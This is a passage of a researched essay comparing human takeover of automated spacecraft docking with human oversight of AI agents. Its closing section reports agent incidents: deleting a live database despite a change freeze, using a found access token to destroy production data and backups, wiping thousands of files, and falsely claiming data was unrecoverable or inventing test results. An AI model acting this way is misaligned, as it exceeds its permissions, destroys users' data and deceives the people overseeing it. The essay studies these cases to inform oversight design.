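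By then NASA was preparing to replace the Shuttle with capsules that private companies would build and operate. In 2011 it required that the capsules' critical systems work autonomously and that the crew be able to override them in every phase of flight. This reversed the arrangement on the Shuttle.

*Automated Software for Crewed Spacecraft* (Dempsey, Van Cise and colleagues, 2021) describes how this worked on Starliner, Boeing's capsule. Its four authors were all NASA flight directors. Starliner's docking sensors were based on those of Orbital Express. On a normal flight, the crew would do almost nothing. The work was divided as follows.

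| Situation | Who acts | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Normal flight, including docking | Software | NASA required autonomy |
| Sudden failure of the rocket | Automatic detection system on the rocket | A person would be too slow |
| Fault in the capsule during launch, such as a cabin leak | Commander, alone or on instructions from the ground | The escape is risky and needs judgement |
| Releasing the parachutes after landing | Crew | Software might release them too early |

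Escaping from a rocket and releasing the parachutes after landing are both irreversible. Software that released the parachutes in mid-air could kill the crew, while waiting a few extra seconds for a person to release them on the ground does little harm. If the rocket is breaking up, a delay of a few seconds could be fatal. The designers therefore let software take some irreversible actions, depending on how fast someone had to act and whether the software could judge the situation correctly.

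NASA's safety rules required that no combination of two failures or mistakes disable or kill anyone, or destroy the spacecraft. Boeing sometimes counted the crew as one of the layers of protection needed to meet this rule. When NASA wanted a test flight with nobody aboard, ground controllers took over most of the crew's safety role, and astronauts on the station were to watch the approach and order an abort if necessary. Near the station, some faults would have left the ground too little time to react, so Boeing wrote extra software to handle them.

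The plan also had Starliner hold outside the safety zone around the station until controllers were satisfied and sent a command to continue. Controllers would also run the raw sensor readings through separate navigation software on the ground, so they could check the position calculated onboard. DART had neither of these checks.

### The clock error of 2019

Starliner never got that far. It launched without a crew on 20 December 2019 and separated from its rocket as planned. It then needed to fire its engines at a set time to reach a stable orbit. The clock that timed this burn should have started at liftoff, but a software error had started it about 11 hours too early. The clock showed that the time for the burn had already passed, so the burn did not happen.

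Controllers in Houston had practised for cases where the automation failed, and they sent Starliner instructions for a burn. But radio interference kept breaking the link, and some commands did not arrive in time. Starliner started the burn while still pointing its solar panels at the Sun, so it fired thrusters in several directions and wasted propellant. It reached a safe orbit but could no longer get to the station, and it landed automatically about 49 hours after liftoff.

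While the spacecraft was still in orbit, engineers looked for other errors and found a second serious one, which they corrected before the return to Earth. NASA's later review covered this error along with the clock and the radio link. Jim Bridenstine, then head of NASA, said astronauts aboard could have taken over when the burn failed and might still have reached the station. That is plausible, since they would not have needed the radio link, but nobody tested it.

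According to Dempsey and colleagues, Starliner's software had cross-checks elsewhere that could have caught an error like this, but not for this burn. Boeing planned to add them. People had made the mistake months before others had to rescue the flight from it.

Intervening in an automatic programme carries its own risks. In one training session, controllers blocked a step that they knew would not work properly. The commands that were supposed to wait for that step ran immediately instead, and the capsule began preparing to enter the atmosphere too early. The controllers had to undo the changes by hand. They also learned in training that they needed someone in the control room whose job was to understand the automation, and they gave this job to the officer who had traditionally written the crew's timetable.

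### Starliner's docking in 2024

Starliner docked automatically without a crew in May 2022. Its first crew, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, reached the station on 6 June 2024. Wilmore, who had flown the Shuttle, took manual control about 260 m away. Eric Berger, who interviewed both astronauts, presents this in *Starliner's flight to the space station was far wilder than most of us thought* (2025) as a response to failing thrusters. Boeing's *CFT Commander Rates Starliner Handling of Manual Flying Tests* (2024) describes it as about an hour of manual test flying. Both may be true, since the thrusters were failing while the crew carried out tests.

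Starliner had 28 small thrusters for manoeuvring, and its software shut down any that seemed to have failed. Two were off by the time Wilmore took over, and soon four were. He could still turn the capsule, sluggishly, but could not move it forward.

Under the flight rules, Starliner should already have turned back. But the crew needed the same thrusters to get home, and Wilmore doubted they could make it back. Flight directors in Houston waived the rule. In its investigation report, quoted in The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026), NASA later concluded that backing off or going straight home could have made the thruster problems worse and put the crew at greater risk.

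The report shows why relying on an automatic abort could have been dangerous on this flight. A healthy Progress could safely retreat to 100 km, but Starliner might not have had anywhere safe to go. Its software would still have aborted the approach if the capsule had drifted too far off course, and Williams said she and Wilmore were getting nervous about that.

To restart the thrusters, controllers needed Wilmore to let go of the controls, which he found hard to do. When the capsule seemed steady enough, he told them "Hands off", and they overrode the flight computer and fired the thrusters it had shut down. This recovered two of them, but then a fifth thruster failed. A second round of restarts recovered all but one.

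Controllers then asked Wilmore to let the automatic system do the docking. He worried that he might not get manual control back, and he had warned the flight directors during training that he might refuse. With only one thruster out, he agreed. The capsule had to arrive within about 4 inches (10 cm) and five degrees of its target, and by his account it came in "right down the middle".

It is hard to credit this docking to manual or automatic control alone, because Wilmore held the capsule in place, ground controllers restored its thrusters, and the computer docked it. He had practised manual rendezvous for years with one of NASA's specialists, but they had never practised losing four thrusters that pushed in the same direction. The report found that manual piloting "did not specifically contribute" to the thruster shutdowns, according to SpaceQ (2026).

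People had made worse decisions before launch. Thrusters had failed on both uncrewed test flights, and NASA accepted the risk without determining whether the thrusters could withstand the heat. In February 2026, NASA classified the flight as its most serious type of mishap, although nobody was hurt.

After the docking, engineers and managers argued for months about whether the crew should return in Starliner. Some people interviewed for the report remembered shouting in the meetings. NASA sent the capsule home empty in September 2024. It landed safely, but another thruster failed on the way down. According to the report, if one more had failed, a crew on board would have died.

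### Dragon and the Chinese ships

SpaceX's Crew Dragon has had much less trouble docking. By February 2026, when the Crew-12 mission arrived, 17 crewed Dragons had reached the International Space Station, and all had docked automatically. So had an uncrewed test capsule and 13 cargo ships of the same basic design. That makes 31 arrivals without a failure to dock. By the 3/n rule from the previous section, the failure rate could still be as high as 10%, although the record of earlier automatic ships makes a rate that high unlikely.

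People had a part in some of those dockings. In March 2023, a sensor on one of the Crew-6 capsule's docking hooks gave a faulty reading. The capsule waited 20 m from the station while engineers on the ground checked that the hook was in the right position. They sent up a software change so that the computer would ignore the sensor, and the capsule docked. The engineers helped by diagnosing the fault, and nobody needed to steer the capsule.

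China also started with automatic docking but trained its crews to dock by hand. The uncrewed Shenzhou 8 docked with a small laboratory, Tiangong-1, in November 2011. The following June, Shenzhou 9 docked with it automatically, carrying three astronauts. Six days later, the crew backed the spacecraft away and Liu Wang docked it again by hand. The crew of Shenzhou 10 did the same in 2013. In January 2022, astronauts on China's current space station tested a system much like TORU by steering a cargo ship in by remote control.

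Routine flights to the Chinese station dock automatically, and China has not announced any failures. China has also used automatic docking on robotic Moon missions. In December 2020, part of the Chang'e 5 lander took off from the Moon with rock samples and docked with a craft in lunar orbit. Chang'e 6 repeated this in 2024. The United States had docked spacecraft in lunar orbit only with astronauts aboard, during Apollo.

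Automatic docking also lets space agencies send an empty ship to a crew in trouble. In December 2022, a Soyuz at the International Space Station lost its coolant, which left its crew of three without a safe ride home. Russia launched an empty Soyuz, which docked automatically in February 2023. China did much the same in November 2025, after debris apparently cracked a window on a Shenzhou. If these replacement ships had needed a pilot, at least one of the three seats on each would have been taken on the way up.

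### When Russian crews still take over

Crews still occasionally take manual control of Russian ships. On 15 December 2015, the automatic system on Soyuz TMA-19M stopped the approach close to the International Space Station because of a thruster fault. The commander, Malenchenko, had used TORU at Mir 21 years earlier. He took over, found the ship out of line with the port, backed away and docked on his next attempt, about ten minutes late.

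In August 2019, Kurs could not lock on properly as an uncrewed Soyuz approached the station. The fault was in the station's equipment, so a better computer on the ship would not have solved the problem. The ship had no TORU system as a backup, and cosmonauts on the station aborted the approach. Three crew members then freed a port with working equipment by moving the Soyuz parked there to the faulty port and docking it by hand. The uncrewed ship docked automatically the next day.

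The most recent case was Progress MS-33, which launched on 22 March 2026. One of its two Kurs antennas failed to deploy. NASA reported that everything else was working and that a cosmonaut would steer the ship in if engineers could not free the antenna. They could not, and two days after launch Sergey Kud-Sverchkov docked it from the station using TORU, according to NASA's *Progress Cargo Craft Docks to Station Resupplying Crew* (2026). It arrived just over six minutes behind schedule, according to the times in Zak's *Progress MS-33 to re-supply the ISS*.

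Kud-Sverchkov used the same kind of system as Tsibliyev, with a very different result. He used it as a backup for a known fault, and everyone had two days' notice that he might have to. Tsibliyev had been testing whether TORU could do far more than cosmonauts had used it for before.

Space agencies still train crews to dock spacecraft manually. In August 2026, *Если автоматика подведёт* ("If the automation fails"; Jin, 2026) reported that two cosmonauts training for the Crew-13 mission had each practised four manual dockings of a Progress, a Russian cargo ship, at different ports. They would travel in a Dragon, which docks itself, but once aboard the station they might have to steer a Progress.

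NASA has also kept manual flying in its Moon missions. Its plan for Artemis II, the first crewed flight of the Orion capsule, set aside about 70 minutes for the astronauts to fly Orion by hand near the rocket stage that had carried it. The stage had no docking port, so they were to approach it, hold position and move around it without touching it. Orion is designed to dock automatically, so the exercise was meant to test how well a crew could fly it if they had to take over.

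## How well do people watch an automatic system and take over when it fails?

People are poor at watching a reliable machine for rare faults. When a fault occurs, they often take over badly, especially if they are out of practice or have only seconds to act. They do better if they have been doing part of the job themselves. Researchers have done few experiments on docking, and the main ones tested people who were already steering, so most of the evidence comes from cockpits, control rooms and driving simulators.

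### Bainbridge's argument

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), writing mainly about factories and power plants that run continuous processes.

Her argument starts with a designer who thinks human operators are unreliable and tries to get rid of them. But the designer makes mistakes too, and some tasks are too hard to automate. The operator still has to do those tasks, watch the automatic system, and take over if it goes wrong.

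Taking over requires skill with the controls. An experienced operator changes a process smoothly with a few actions, while a beginner overshoots one way and then the other. This skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent months watching may control the process like a beginner. The expert also has to take over when something is already wrong, which takes more skill than usual. If the process then responds oddly, the operator has trouble telling whether the fault or their own clumsy correction caused it.

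Taking over also requires knowing how the plant behaves, which operators learn by controlling it and seeing what happens. Classroom teaching is a weak substitute. Operators also need to know what the plant is doing at the moment. Bainbridge noted that those who ran plants by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this. Someone who has to take over at once doesn't have that time. She also worried that the automatic plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, and that their successors would never have those skills.

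Experiments going back to the 1940s have shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. An alarm can detect problems instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a written log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. And if engineers installed a computer because it makes decisions faster and better than a person, the operator cannot check those decisions as they are made, and can at most judge whether the results look acceptable.

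The half-hour limit matters less in docking, because the final approach takes only minutes and the crew know when it will start. The crew of Soyuz 15 missed a fault they had never learned to recognise, and the crew of Soyuz 25 misread a view their simulator had never shown them. Those failures fit what Bainbridge wrote about skill and knowledge better than what she wrote about attention.

Her advice on whether a person should be in control depended on how quickly a failure develops and whether stopping is safe.

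| Situation | Bainbridge's advice |
|---|---|
| Stopping is simple and cheap | Let the machine shut down automatically |
| The process can be left for several minutes | A person can work out what is wrong and shut it down |
| There is less time, but more than a few seconds | Drill people in set responses on a realistic simulator, and automate any steps they have no time for |
| The failure takes a few seconds and gives no warning | Rely on an automatic response; if nobody can make one reliable enough and the cost of failure is unacceptable, do not build the system |

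### Three ways that watching goes wrong

Complacency means checking a machine less than its reliability justifies, usually because it has worked well so far. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), people flew a simple simulator while an automatic system monitored the engines and sometimes missed a fault. People caught only about a third of the missed faults when the system's reliability stayed the same, compared with about four-fifths when it kept changing. The problem largely disappeared when people had nothing to do except watch the engines. Complacency may therefore partly be a sensible way to divide attention between tasks, though it makes people more likely to miss the machine's failures.

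Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation even when other evidence shows that it is wrong. It also includes failing to act because the machine has given no warning. Unlike complacency, which is a failure to look at the evidence, automation bias can lead people to follow the machine's recommendation even after they have looked.

The out-of-the-loop problem is the loss of awareness and skill in people who watch an automatic system instead of operating it. It can affect even people who are paying full attention, because they learn less from seeing a machine move a control than from moving it themselves.

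Watching an automatic system isn't necessarily restful. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior, and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) combined 41 studies with 1,482 participants and found no significant difference in mental workload between partly automated and manual driving. Earlier studies had disagreed about whether drivers look away from the road more when the car is steering.

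### What happens when the machine does more

If more automation improves routine work but makes recovery from failures worse, designers have to trade one off against the other. Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014), in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, looked for this pattern in 18 experiments. They ranked automatic systems by how much of the task each system did, from gathering information to analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out.

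More automation clearly improved performance while everything worked, and tended to reduce workload. But when the automation failed, people who had relied on more of it knew less about the situation and did worse. These problems were most likely when the automation chose what to do as well as analysing information. By that measure, a radar that shows a pilot the closing speed is a safer aid than a computer that decides when to brake.

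Jamieson and Skraaning argue that these 18 studies do not support applying the result to complex workplaces, because complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and a trade-off found in simple ones might not carry over. A spacecraft is also a complex workplace, so this seems a fair warning against using the meta-analysis to predict how often a trained crew would fail. The experiments still show that the trade-off can happen.

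In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, Mica Endsley and David Kaber tested which part of the job a person should keep. Thirty people did a simulated control task with different parts automated, and the automation sometimes failed. Automating the actions helped people most while the automation worked, but they recovered worse after a failure if the machine had been acting for them.

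*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) comes closer to the question of irreversible actions, because its simulated task ended with the release of a weapon. In one version, the computer found and identified the target and the pilot controlled the release. In another, the computer did everything. Pilots who controlled the release responded faster to a separate monitoring task than those who only watched. Tracking error was significantly higher under fully manual control than in either automated version. Keeping the last step seems to have kept people more alert without making them do all the work. But faster responses don't show that pilots would make better decisions about whether to fire, and a pilot who controls the release may still have too little information to refuse.

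### Brody's simulated dockings

Adam Brody's experiments show how quickly people can learn to dock by hand. In *Spacecraft Flight Simulation* (Brody, 1988), ten aeronautics students at MIT flew a simulated 5-tonne craft to a space station from 305 m away. After two practice dockings at 0.3 m/s, they did ten runs at each of four starting speeds, from 3 to 9 m/s. A run counted as a success only if the craft made contact at between 0.05 and 0.15 m/s and within 23 cm of the correct line.

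NASA's rule of thumb limits closing speed to 0.1% of the distance per second. Under that rule, each approach would have taken about 45 minutes. The quickest students averaged under two minutes. Some failed in more than a tenth of their runs, but the six safest failed only three times in 120 attempts at the two highest speeds. Brody picked those six after seeing the results, reasoning that NASA would also choose its pilots. Unlike Beregovoi on Soyuz 3, the students were in no danger if they crashed, always had a lit station, and never had to turn the craft.

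General flying skill was evidently a poor substitute for practice at docking. In *Measurement of Performance Using Acceleration Control and Pulse Control*, Brody and Ellis had nine airline pilots each complete 72 simulated dockings. They expected the pilots to be unusually good, but judged that the pilots neither learned faster nor performed better than earlier groups with far less flying experience. The pilots practised until they reached a set standard before the test began, yet they kept getting faster during it.

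The pilots also made errors by using controls they didn't need. Each run began with the craft correctly lined up from side to side, but they sometimes pushed it sideways by accident and then had to correct it. They used more fuel on this when they started from further away. Brody and Ellis thought this was probably because a longer flight gave them more time to make the mistake.

In a later paper for NASA's *Fourth Annual Workshop on Space Operations Applications and Research (SOAR '90)* (1991), Brody tested how well people recovered from a false thruster firing, a fault similar to the one on Gemini 8. But these people, too, were flying the craft by hand when the fault occurred. Recovering while steering is easier than taking over after watching for a long time, because someone who is steering already knows how the craft was moving just before the fault.

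### When people check an AI system

Many people also work with artificial intelligence by watching a machine and then deciding whether to overrule it. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments that measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. On average, the two together did better than people alone, but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than whichever of the two did better alone.

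Whether people and an AI system did better together than either did alone depended on which was better to begin with. In an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time and people 55%. Together they scored 69%, because people sometimes overruled the AI when it was right. In an experiment on identifying birds, people scored 81% and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. People who were better at the task also seem to have been better at knowing when to trust the AI.

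Most of these experiments tested advice on ordinary decisions, and few involved watching for a rare disaster. Still, a little arithmetic shows why the same problem affects a person supervising a very reliable system. Suppose that the system fails on a share p of its runs and the person rescues a share c of those failures, but spoils a share f of the runs that were going well. The failure rate with the person is

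p(1 − c) + (1 − p)f

Without the person it is p, so adding the person reduces failures only if

pc > (1 − p)f.

If an automatic system fails once in 100 runs and the person supervising it rescues a third of the failures, that person must spoil fewer than about one good run in 300 to prevent more failures than they cause. If the system fails once in 1,000 runs and the rescue rate stays the same, the limit is about one in 3,000. A supervisor who sometimes interferes wrongly therefore becomes harder to justify as the system improves.

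That calculation treats all failures as equally bad. Stopping an approach to a space station unnecessarily may only use some extra fuel and require a second attempt, while missing a real fault could cause a collision. A person who stops too many good approaches may therefore still be worth having. The case for letting people fly an approach is weaker than the case for letting them stop it, because a person who is steering can cause a collision as well as prevent one.

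More recent experiments confirm that people often miss a language model's mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning* (Qazi et al., 2025) describes a randomised trial in which 44 doctors in Pakistan could consult diagnoses from OpenAI's GPT-4o on six written cases. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the diagnoses for three cases. Those doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the doctors given error-free advice.

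The doctors had taken 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to judge its answers critically, and they were free to ignore the model. The researchers chose the errors, so the trial does not measure how often doctors would be misled in practice. Today's models are also much better than GPT-4o, but people who use a better model get less practice at catching errors, which is what worried Bainbridge.

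### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, at 35,000 feet (10,700 m) over the Atlantic. Ice crystals probably blocked the tubes that measured its airspeed, according to the 2012 final report of the BEA, France's air accident investigators. The speed readings became inconsistent and the autopilot disconnected. The two co-pilots had to fly by hand while the captain was resting outside the cockpit.

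The aircraft could still fly well, and reliable speed readings came back within about a minute. The crew had to hold the nose angle and engine power roughly steady until then. Instead, the pilot at the controls raised the nose. The aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift to hold it up. It hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people aboard.

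A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither pilot mentioned it. Later the warning became misleading, because it stopped when the measured speed dropped so low that the computer rejected the readings as invalid. Lowering the nose, which was the right thing to do, brought the readings back and set off the warning again. No cockpit instrument directly showed the angle at which the air was meeting the wings, which would have revealed the stall.

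The BEA found that neither co-pilot had been trained to fly by hand or deal with unreliable speed readings at high altitude. They had the authority to act and more than four minutes to do so, but that was not enough without a clear picture of what was happening and practice at handling it.

### What a good takeover needs

A person needs time to understand the situation as well as to reach the controls. In Eriksson and Stanton's *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), 26 drivers in a simulator took between about 2 and 26 seconds to take back control when asked to, with no emergency. Crew Dragon's rule is that the crew leave any abort to the computer in roughly the last 25 seconds of a docking. That looks sensible given these times, though astronauts watching a docking should be much readier than a driver reading a magazine.

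The machine also has to make its failure obvious. Bainbridge noted that an automatic controller can hide a fault by correcting for its effects, so nobody sees the trend until the controller can no longer compensate. She wanted automatic systems to detect unusual corrections and to fail obviously. Adding alarms doesn't always help, since a panel full of flashing red lights mostly confuses people. Igla's failure on Soyuz 15 was hard to notice because it gave the crew a false distance that looked like any other reading.

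Being able to see the situation without relying on the failed system also matters, but Brody's experiments gave conflicting results on how much instruments help. In the 1988 study, failed dockings rose by 80% when he removed the displays of distance and speed. The true effect may have been larger, because the students did those runs last, when they were most practiced, and he didn't count arriving too slowly as a failure. But *Remote Operation of an Orbital Maneuvering Vehicle in Simulated Docking Maneuvers* (Brody, 1990) found that removing the same kind of display made no significant difference. In the earlier study, at least, people still had a clear view of a well-lit station. Tsibliyev, who hit Mir, had lost his radar and had only a poor television picture to replace it.

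The evidence that skill fades is strongest for jobs that people used to do themselves. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, studied doctors at four Polish centres who had started using AI to help them find growths in the bowel. In examinations done without AI, the share in which they found a growth that can become cancerous fell from 28.4% before AI was introduced to 22.4% in the few months afterwards. This was a before-and-after comparison of 1,443 patients, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload could explain some of the fall.

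Hardly any experiments isolate the effect of authority, so the best evidence is historical. The crew of Soyuz 8 were willing to take over, but their craft drifted out of reach while they waited for permission. Authority also has to be clear. Bainbridge, citing earlier work on sharing tasks with computers, wrote that people must know which tasks the computer is doing and how, or they will have the same problems as a human team that hasn't settled who is responsible for what.

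### Can training and better displays fix it?

Operators can largely keep up their manual skills through practice, as Bainbridge herself thought. She suggested letting them control the plant by hand for a short time on every shift, or giving them simulator practice where that was impractical. Airlines do something similar. Brody's 1991 paper quotes the observation that pilots still fly even highly automated aircraft by hand, if only to keep up the skill in case the automatic system fails. Cosmonauts practice with TORU for the same reason, and that practice proved useful when a Progress lost an antenna in 2026.

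Displays can help by showing what the machine is aiming for alongside what it is doing. Bainbridge doubted this would be enough, because people stop looking at a display that rarely shows a problem. She also suspected that a display could be too easy to read. People remember information better when they have to think about it, so an operator who takes in everything at a glance may learn less about how the plant works.

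Training also has a more basic limit, because nobody can rehearse a fault that nobody has thought of. Bainbridge proposed teaching general problem-solving, using faults the trainer knows about but the trainee does not. She found it odd to train operators to follow instructions and then expect them to think for themselves when the instructions didn't cover a situation. The Soviet programme treated its cosmonauts this way. Wilmore's years of practice, by contrast, helped him hold Starliner steady through a combination of thruster failures he had never rehearsed.

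All this costs money, and Bainbridge expected the most reliable systems to need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice on the job. Operators at a plant with frequent alarms get practice at no extra cost, but managers of a system that has run for years without trouble have to pay for training that their operators may never need.

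## Which actions by AI systems resemble a docking, and which do not?

Robotic surgery resembles a docking fairly closely, while deleting a database or sending a payment hardly does. A docking takes minutes of skilled steering towards a port that everyone agrees is the right one. When an AI agent deletes a database, there is nothing to steer, and what matters is whether the database should be deleted at all. The person in charge may have seconds or days to decide, depending on how the system is set up.

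### How much slack an action leaves

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow called a system tightly coupled if each step quickly sets off the next, in a fixed order, with little spare time or material to absorb a mistake. Designers have to build in any margin beforehand, because operators can rarely improvise one after trouble starts. In a loosely coupled organisation, such as a university, people can put off a decision or do things in a different order. A single action can also be tightly coupled, if its parts affect each other quickly and leave little slack to correct an error.

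Perrow also asked whether the parts of a system could interact in ways that nobody expected. He classed space missions as both tightly coupled and complex in this sense, and he thought the people who run such systems face contradictory demands. They have to obey a central plan quickly because of the tight coupling, but they also need the freedom to investigate on the spot because of the complexity. Soviet trainers demanded both of cosmonauts.

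A spacecraft can stop and wait at most points in its approach, so only the last seconds of a docking are close-coupled. Designers can add slack to a computer command too. Until April 2026, the cloud company Railway had two ways to delete a volume, or block of storage. A customer who used the website had 48 hours to undo the deletion. The same request was close-coupled when a program sent it through Railway's API, the interface for other software, because Railway then deleted the volume immediately and permanently, according to Abdelwahab on the company's blog.

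### Four actions compared with a docking

| | Docking | Deleting a live database | Large payment | Robot surgery | Weapon release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to decide | Minutes, with pauses | As long as needed beforehand, seconds once it starts | Usually hours or days | Seconds during a cut, longer between steps | Seconds to days |
| What the person sees | Target, distance, speed | A command, often without its effect | Amount and payee, but not always who is behind the account | The tissue, by camera | Mostly what sensors report |
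| Could the person do it? | Yes, with training | Yes, easily | Yes, easily | Yes, if a surgeon | Often, but too slowly against missiles |
| Safe retreat | Usually, until the last metre or two | Before it starts, or while an undo period lasts | Until the money moves | Not always, since the patient may be bleeding | Before release, rarely after |
| How often | A few dozen a year at most | Rarely, among thousands of harmless commands | Up to thousands a day | Many steps in each operation | Rarely, except in war |
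| Is failure visible? | At once | Usually soon | Sometimes only after days | Often, but some injuries show up later | Sometimes never |
| Fixed rules or learned behaviour? | Mostly fixed rules | Learned | Either | Learned, in experimental robots | Either |

Surgery is the closest match to docking, because the work is physical and continuous, and a trained person can see it and do it. Most surgical robots in use today are under the manual control of a surgeon at a console, but that may change. In 2025 researchers at Johns Hopkins University reported that a robot trained on videos of surgery had clipped and cut the duct and artery of eight pig gallbladders, outside the body, with nobody steering. A surgeon supervising such a robot would be in much the same position as a crew watching an automatic approach, and could order a pause before each cut. But a docking craft can usually back away, whereas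 a patient with an open artery keeps bleeding after the robot stops. Surgery may therefore be more like Starliner's approach in 2024, when retreating could have been more dangerous than going on.

Weapon release is similar to docking in speed, at least in air defence; a planned strike leaves much more time. In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet near the Kuwaiti border, killing both men aboard, after the Patriot system classified the jet as an incoming missile. According to the British Ministry of Defence's inquiry, the battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They had the authority to refuse, but almost everything they knew came from the system they were supposed to be checking.

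Weapons differ from docking most in what counts as success. A docking succeeds when the craft touch gently at the right port, which instruments can measure. A missile can work perfectly and still kill the wrong people. Whether a target is lawful depends on who is there and what they are doing, and measurements of distance and speed can't determine that. The people under attack may also be trying to deceive the sensors, while a docking target is normally built to make docking easier.

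A large payment is much less like a docking, because most payers can delay it for an hour without harm and it takes no steering skill. Human approval can still fail, even with plenty of time. In August 2020 Citibank meant to pay about $8 million in interest to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon, but sent them nearly $900 million. A US district court found in 2021 that three people had approved the transfer, all believing that ticking one box would keep the principal inside the bank, when they needed to tick three. The screen did not show them what the payment would do. Some lenders refused to return the money until Citibank won on appeal in 2022.

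Deleting a database has even less in common with flying a spacecraft, because having a person type the command instead of an agent makes it no safer. The person's advantage is knowing what the data is for and whether anyone still needs it. The useful precedent from docking is therefore Crew Dragon's stop 20 m from the station, where people decide whether the spacecraft should continue, rather than manual piloting.

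### What AI agents have destroyed

In July 2025 the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out a coding agent made by Replit. He had declared a freeze on all changes, but the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, as Fortune (2025) reported. The agent then wrongly told him that a rollback, which restores an earlier version, would not work. Lemkin later tried one and recovered the data.

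The best-known case of seemingly irreversible damage by an AI agent turned out to be reversible. If the user had believed the agent's claim that the data could not be recovered, though, the loss would have been permanent in practice. Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones, which protects the live data even if an agent ignores its instructions again.

In April 2026 an AI agent deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. The agent, the coding tool Cursor running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing routine work in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when its login details did not match. It found an access token on the developer's machine and used it to delete the storage volume that held both the database and the backups through Railway's API.

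The deletion took nine seconds, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. Nobody could have been expected to intervene in that time. PocketOS fell back on a three-month-old copy, and its founder spent a day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records and emails. Railway recovered the data after two days, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). By 1 May, the API had the same 48-hour undo period as the website, according to Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026).

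When the founder asked why it had done this, the agent wrote a long confession that it had guessed instead of checking. That text is weak evidence, because a language model can write a plausible explanation of its behaviour whether or not the explanation is true. The token and the missing delay are better documented, and both resulted from decisions people had made.

Another deletion was slower but still too fast for a person to follow. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, allegedly wiped 48,000 files in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. At a steady rate, a person who took ten seconds to notice and react would have lost more than 4,600 files. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* traces the loss to junctions, which are folders that point to another place on the disk.

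Some reports are less well supported. In October 2026, *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* (Tom's Hardware) relayed a Swedish newspaper's story that an agent had erased a finished season of a reality programme. The raw footage survived, but the editors had to start again. *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reported that the broadcaster, TV4, blamed human error and denied that AI was involved. The deletion should not count as an AI incident without better evidence.

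*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) lists 487 AI agent incidents disclosed between 2022 and 2026 and separates harm to real people or companies from attacks that researchers only demonstrated. It counts the Replit deletion as real harm. It counts a 2025 attack that used an email to extract data from Microsoft's Copilot assistant as a demonstration, because nobody documented a victim.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Among the reports that made clear whether the harm could be repaired, 40% described unrecoverable harm, 31% an easy fix and 29% a fix that took a lot of work. The permanent losses included personal documents with no backup and work that nobody had saved elsewhere. They also included leaked passwords and access keys, because a leak can't be undone.

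People tend to report disasters more than near misses, so 40% is not the chance that an agent's mistake will be permanent. The reports do suggest that people whose only copy of their data is on a laptop suffer most, because, unlike Replit's and Railway's customers, they have no company keeping another copy.

Where Zhong and colleagues could tell, users noticed the harm at once in 83% of cases. The agent carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% of cases, and in 11% it gave a false account, such as invented test results. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) found data loss in 31% of the coding-agent failures it examined. In one failure it describes, which built up over eight hours, the agent deleted 3,421 lines of working code and added 555 lines that did not work. The problem there was a lack of attention, since there was plenty of time to stop the agent.

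### How closely people watch their agents

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on how people supervise agents, though they cover only its own products. By default, Claude Code used to ask for permission before each risky step. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let it run without asking in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it 750 times did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the work Claude Code does between the user's messages. The median turn lasted 45 seconds, and the longest lasted over 45 minutes.

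Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in when needed, or in docking terms, from human in the loop to human on the loop. That is probably right about many users, but interruptions are weak evidence that they were watching for danger. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical details or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow or doing too much (17%). On Anthropic's API, humans were involved in a smaller share of actions on complex tasks (67%) than on the simplest ones (87%).

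In the same study, Claude classified nearly a million individual actions by agents. Irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer, made up 0.8% of them by its classification. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of all actions, but the true share is probably lower, because Anthropic's checks showed that Claude sometimes found human involvement where there was none.

A person who must approve an AI system's actions may still miss a dangerous one. By August 2026, Anthropic had found that Claude Code's users approved 97% of permission requests (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't by itself show that users miss dangerous ones. To check whether they do, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding tasks and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command.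 Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

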